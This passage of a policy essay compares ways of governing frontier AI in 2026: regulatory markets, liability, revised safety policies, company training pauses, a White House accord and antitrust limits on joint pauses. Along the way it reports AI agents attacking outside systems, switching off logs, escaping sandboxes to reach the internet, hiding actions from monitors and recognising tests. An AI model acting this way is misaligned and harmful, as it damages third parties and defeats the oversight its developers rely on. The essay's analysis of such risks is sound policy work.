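| When other developers face a rule | Month 2 for the regulator's other clients, perhaps month 6 for everyone else | Perhaps month 18, after public comment and lawsuits |
| What could go wrong | The regulator fears losing a client | The agency lacks staff, or politicians tell it to wait |

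The private regulator can write a new requirement sooner than the public agency, but only for its own clients. Competing regulators may not hear of the problem, especially if the first one treats how it detects the behaviour as a trade secret. The public agency can warn every developer on the same day, even if a binding rule takes much longer.

A law could combine private regulators with a public agency that has emergency powers, and require the regulators to tell the agency about any new danger within a day. The FRONTIER Act has the two main parts of this design, licensed private assessors and emergency orders.

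Both columns of the table start when an engineer notices a problem, but Virkkunen complained that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. If nobody notices until month 6, both designs are delayed by five months, during which the model can act without logs.

### The democratic cost of speed

The US executive branch has acted much faster than any statute discussed so far. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a reported vulnerability, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes this as a de facto licensing regime and an argument for proper legislation. The administration lifted the controls around the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues.

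But Congress had not voted on the standard that Fable failed to meet. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). By then the White House had asked frontier developers to comment on a draft of its voluntary safety standards, but at the end of July it had still not published the draft. The companies could therefore influence the standards before voters could read them. Officials who act quickly and privately are also easier to capture, because a company has fewer people to persuade and outsiders have less chance to object.

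Private regulators put decisions further from voters. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government still chooses the outcome. This answers the objection if the government defines the outcome precisely, but if it asks only for "reasonably safe" AI, the private regulator decides how much risk the public should bear.

Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report, describes Senate talks in September about letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. As a safeguard, the government might have to involve a federal court to block a release, and companies could challenge the decision there. This would protect companies from a reckless regulator, but it would not help people harmed because the regulator was too timid. A legislature could also make emergency orders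 lapse after, say, 60 days unless the agency published its reasons. The agency could then act quickly but would have to explain any order it wanted to keep in force.

### Which premises the designs answer

| Design | Premises it helps with | Premises it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Soft law | Delay, and partly divided authority | Company influence, weak enforcement |
| Broad statute with expiring rules | Delay | Company influence, at each renewal |
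| Regulatory market | Delay, and partly divided authority | Company influence, if clients choose their regulator |
| Opt-in certification | Delay | Weak enforcement, since developers can stay out |
| Permanent expert body | Delay, dependence on company information, weak enforcement | Company influence, if the body becomes a single target |

Every design helps with delay, so the second premise is the easiest to weaken. Company influence is harder to reduce, but the Gujarat trial suggests that controlling who chooses and pays the inspector makes a large difference. The designs can reduce the problem of divided authority only if other governments cooperate, since a private regulator licensed in ten countries has no power in an eleventh that refuses to take part.

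These designs determine who judges whether a model is aligned, but none of them solves the problem that alignment is hard to specify and verify. A regulatory market might fund research into better methods. Until that research succeeds, private regulators and public inspectors must both judge a model by tests that it may recognise as tests.

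## Controls outside regulation and how far they depend on it

Some of the tightest restraints on frontier developers in 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training some of their most capable models, although no law required it. Regulation alone may be unreliable, but this would hardly matter if companies will restrain themselves voluntarily, because regulation would never have to work alone. Whether it matters depends on how much the other controls achieve and how many of them would survive without public rules behind them.

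### Damages and insurance

The prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to prevent harm, and it can change decisions long before any court rules. It applies to every company with assets that a court can reach. Suppose a better-sealed test environment costs a developer $c$ a year and cuts the annual chance of an accident from $p_0$ to $p_1$. If the accident would do harm $H$, the company has assets $A$, and the victims can prove their case with probability $q$, a company that thinks only about money will build the environment when

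$$q\,(p_0-p_1)\min(H,A) > c$$

Take a developer with \$40 billion in assets and a precaution that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%:

| Harm from an accident | Chance of proving the case | Yearly value of the precaution to the developer | Yearly value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 billion | 100% | \$80 million | \$80 million |
| \$10 billion | 50% | \$40 million | \$80 million |
| \$1 trillion | 100% | \$320 million | \$8 billion |

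If the precaution costs \$50 million, the developer pays for it in the first case but not in the second. In the third, it would not pay for a \$400 million precaution that would prevent \$8 billion of expected harm to society, because bankruptcy caps its own loss at \$40 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

A company's high market value overstates how much it could pay for a catastrophe it caused. That value depends on the profits investors expect in future, and much of it would vanish on the day of the catastrophe. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts Anthropic's market value at around \$1.3 trillion in late November, which would probably cover almost any accident, but only if the company kept that value afterwards.

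Proving whose agent did the damage may be the more common difficulty. Even OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A victim with fewer engineers might never find out, particularly if the agent had switched off its logs.

Insurers could do some of a regulator's work. They can charge careless developers more, or insist on an inspection before offering cover, as American fire insurers did when they paid for the electrical testing that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s. Fire insurers could learn from many past fires, but insurers of frontier AI have almost no record of large claims. Because copies of a model share its flaws, many customers could also claim at once. Bankruptcy limits what a developer can lose, so developers have little reason to insure against larger losses unless the law requires it. American law has required nuclear operators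 to carry cover since 1957, in exchange for a limit on their liability.

Liability is probably the control outside regulation that depends on it least, because a lawsuit needs a court but not a regulator. It would work better if rules required developers to keep logs and report incidents, because victims could then find out what happened. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, proposes combining AI liability rules with mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models.

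### A promise that a company can rewrite

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. The commitment was about as direct a control on misalignment as a company can offer, because it covered models before they went on sale.

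Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI says the main justification was a collective action problem: the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Anthropic instead publishes safety goals and risk reports, with provision for outside reviewers.

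Critics can argue that Anthropic's new promise lapses when competition is fiercest, which is when people most need it. Defenders can reply that the old promise would probably have broken under the same pressure, and that it is better for a company to keep a modest promise than to abandon a bold one. Both arguments suggest that the policy could not restrain a developer whose rivals were close behind.

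Anthropic never expected the policy to work alone. It hoped that such policies would become industry standards or inform AI laws, and that reaching a dangerous threshold would be a good time to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Companies can revise their safety policies with almost none of the delay of regulation. Anthropic's was already at version 3.4 by 8 July. The same speed lets a company weaken its policy before outsiders have had time to review it. California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety plans they publish and explain any important change within 30 days, but developers still write the plans and can change them.

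### Four pauses

What the companies did in 2026 was in some ways stricter than what they had promised.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, announced in August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, disclosed around the start of September | Several weeks | Its own models' break-ins |
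| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, from September | 11 days | A research model got limited internet access |
| Anthropic | Early training of its next model, moved from November to January | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause came with a shift of resources towards safety. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

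A company can pause training within hours, which directly stops training that might make a model's misalignment worse. But a pause binds only the company that chooses it, and that company decides when it has done enough to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that some of these flaws had let the agents move between systems and reach the live internet.

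Outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI's monitoring of its agents was enough. In a pilot review, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every such weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's November decision to delay its next model by six weeks was different because no accident forced it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the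 delay would use up nearly half of it. The delay is smaller relative to the technology's progress, since the length of task that models complete grows by about 16% in six weeks at METR's full-series rate.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September applied to more companies than any of these pauses. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

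1. Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

The first layer describes the summer's break-ins quite precisely, and the companies accepted it while Congress was still arguing over its bills. However, Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to test. The same arrangement produced false reports in the Gujarat trial.

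President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The article also says that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

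The accord might have some indirect force, because the FTC could treat false claims of compliance as deceptive. Any penalty would then come from consumer protection law, which is regulation. The signatories also accepted that the accord's measures might become law, so it could serve as a first draft of legislation.

### Employees

A frontier developer depends on fairly few researchers, and its rivals would gladly hire them. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and points out that they asked for the means to slow down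 later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter was less of a revolt than it might appear. Some signatories went further when speaking for themselves. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

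Employees have the most influence when they can credibly leave, or when they know something the public doesn't. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and later spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters. Resigning can draw attention to a danger, but it also ends the employee's access to the evidence.

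Whistleblowers depend heavily on law. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but training a worrying model may break no law. SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a substantial danger. Whistleblowers also need an official with the power to act on their reports.

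### Alignment research

Other controls only manage misalignment, but better alignment methods would address its cause. In the 2025 work that found models increasingly recognising tests, OpenAI and Apollo Research also trained a model to reason about rules against deception before it acted. Covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. Some of this improvement may have come from the model recognising more of the tests. A rate of 0.4% would still mean 4,000 covert actions in a million tasks, although real tasks should provoke fewer of them than tests designed to do so.

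This kind of work can move quickly. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological safeguards between 20 April and 11 September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. The safeguards address misuse, and it is generally easier to check whether a model has revealed a dangerous recipe than whether it has the right aims.

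Nobody can predict when research will produce a reliable method, and publishing one doesn't oblige anyone to use it. If a method made training 10% more expensive or a model slightly less capable, a company in a close race would have a reason not to use it. Even if four out of five developers were careful, most of the danger would then remain because of the fifth, just as most of it remained in the earlier calculation even though nine countries were careful. Once a reliable method exists, an order from a regulator is the surest way to get the fifth developer to use it. Research would therefore make regulation more useful by weakening the argument's first premise.

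### The cost of slowing alone

Axios calls the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, each number is one developer's gain, in arbitrary units, given what it and its rival do.

| | Rival slows | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 4 | 1 |

The developer gains more by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. If a government imposed a fine of 2 units on any company that continued, continuing would be worth 2 if the rival slowed and −1 if it continued, so both would slow.

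The developers may face an easier problem than this. If a company thinks that racing ahead alone would endanger even itself, the 4 in the table is really a 2, and the company would prefer to slow down as long as its rival did. Anthropic's position in June fits this version better. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it expected to slow down or pause as long as its closest competitors did the same and could prove it. Such a company would slow down without the threat of a fine, but only with proof that its rivals had slowed too.

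Without that proof, appeals achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month halt to large training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused. He also cites Anthropic's warning that a pause by one company would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

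Companies could try to arrange a joint pause by contract. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer pause the relevant work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause similar work, and everyone would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

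American antitrust law is an obstacle to stronger agreements between AI companies, such as a pause in development. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that a pause is needed for safety might not help, since the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. Companies that lost such a case could owe three times the damage they had caused.

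A pause that each company chooses separately, as happened in 2026, raises little legal concern. A binding joint pause is the strongest private control, but it could be unlawful unless Congress permits or requires it. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

### Why sceptics of regulation still want governments to act

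People who doubt that officials will write good technical rules may still want them to coordinate a slowdown, because governments can compel every domestic developer to take part, send inspectors to check, and negotiate with China. OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

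In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants a law that could slow it. He would let regulators block internal training as well as commercial release. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a company can end a pause sooner by building safer technology. He suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

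Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily, about 16% to 23% of that period. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition reduces voluntary restraint.

Support for a pause can be read as self-interested, since a pause can lock in companies' current positions and the leader has the most to gain from that. Felstead accepts that any legal exception for safety would need conditions to prevent it from becoming a cover for collusion. Companies would also have a strong incentive to capture a government body that decided on pauses.

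The opposite view is that competition and reputation already make developers careful. Much of the evidence for it comes from Amodei, who describes a "Race to the Top" in which he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Investors may not object to caution, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after it announced the November delay.

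This evidence is real but limited. The account of recruiting comes from the head of the company that benefits from it, and shares can rise on a single morning for many reasons. Companies also gain reputation only for what outsiders can see, such as a published pause, and outsiders can't see a weak test environment inside a company that says little. Even visible effort doesn't guarantee a good reputation. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe laboratory. Amodei calls the effects of his race "very strong" but still asks for legislation.

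### How the controls combine

These controls are much faster than legislation, and some apply to models that no statute yet covers. But they can't replace regulation, because most of them have its other weaknesses to a greater degree. Companies write their own policies, whereas they can only influence regulation. A voluntary accord has no enforcement, and a developer abroad can ignore an American letter or lawsuit more easily than a condition for selling in Europe.

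Regulation is also considerably less effective without controls outside it. If developers had done only what enforceable rules required in 2026, none of the four pauses would have happened, and OpenAI would have kept training in September with flaws that let agents reach the internet.

Combining controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a regulator and a company's safety team each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. But if 15% of dangerous models recognise every test and behave well in it, both checks will miss all of those. Just over 15% will then get through, even if the checks' other mistakes are independent, and a third team running similar tests would hardly improve on that. A control that doesn't rely on the model's behaviour in a test, such as limiting what an agent can reach, would add more.
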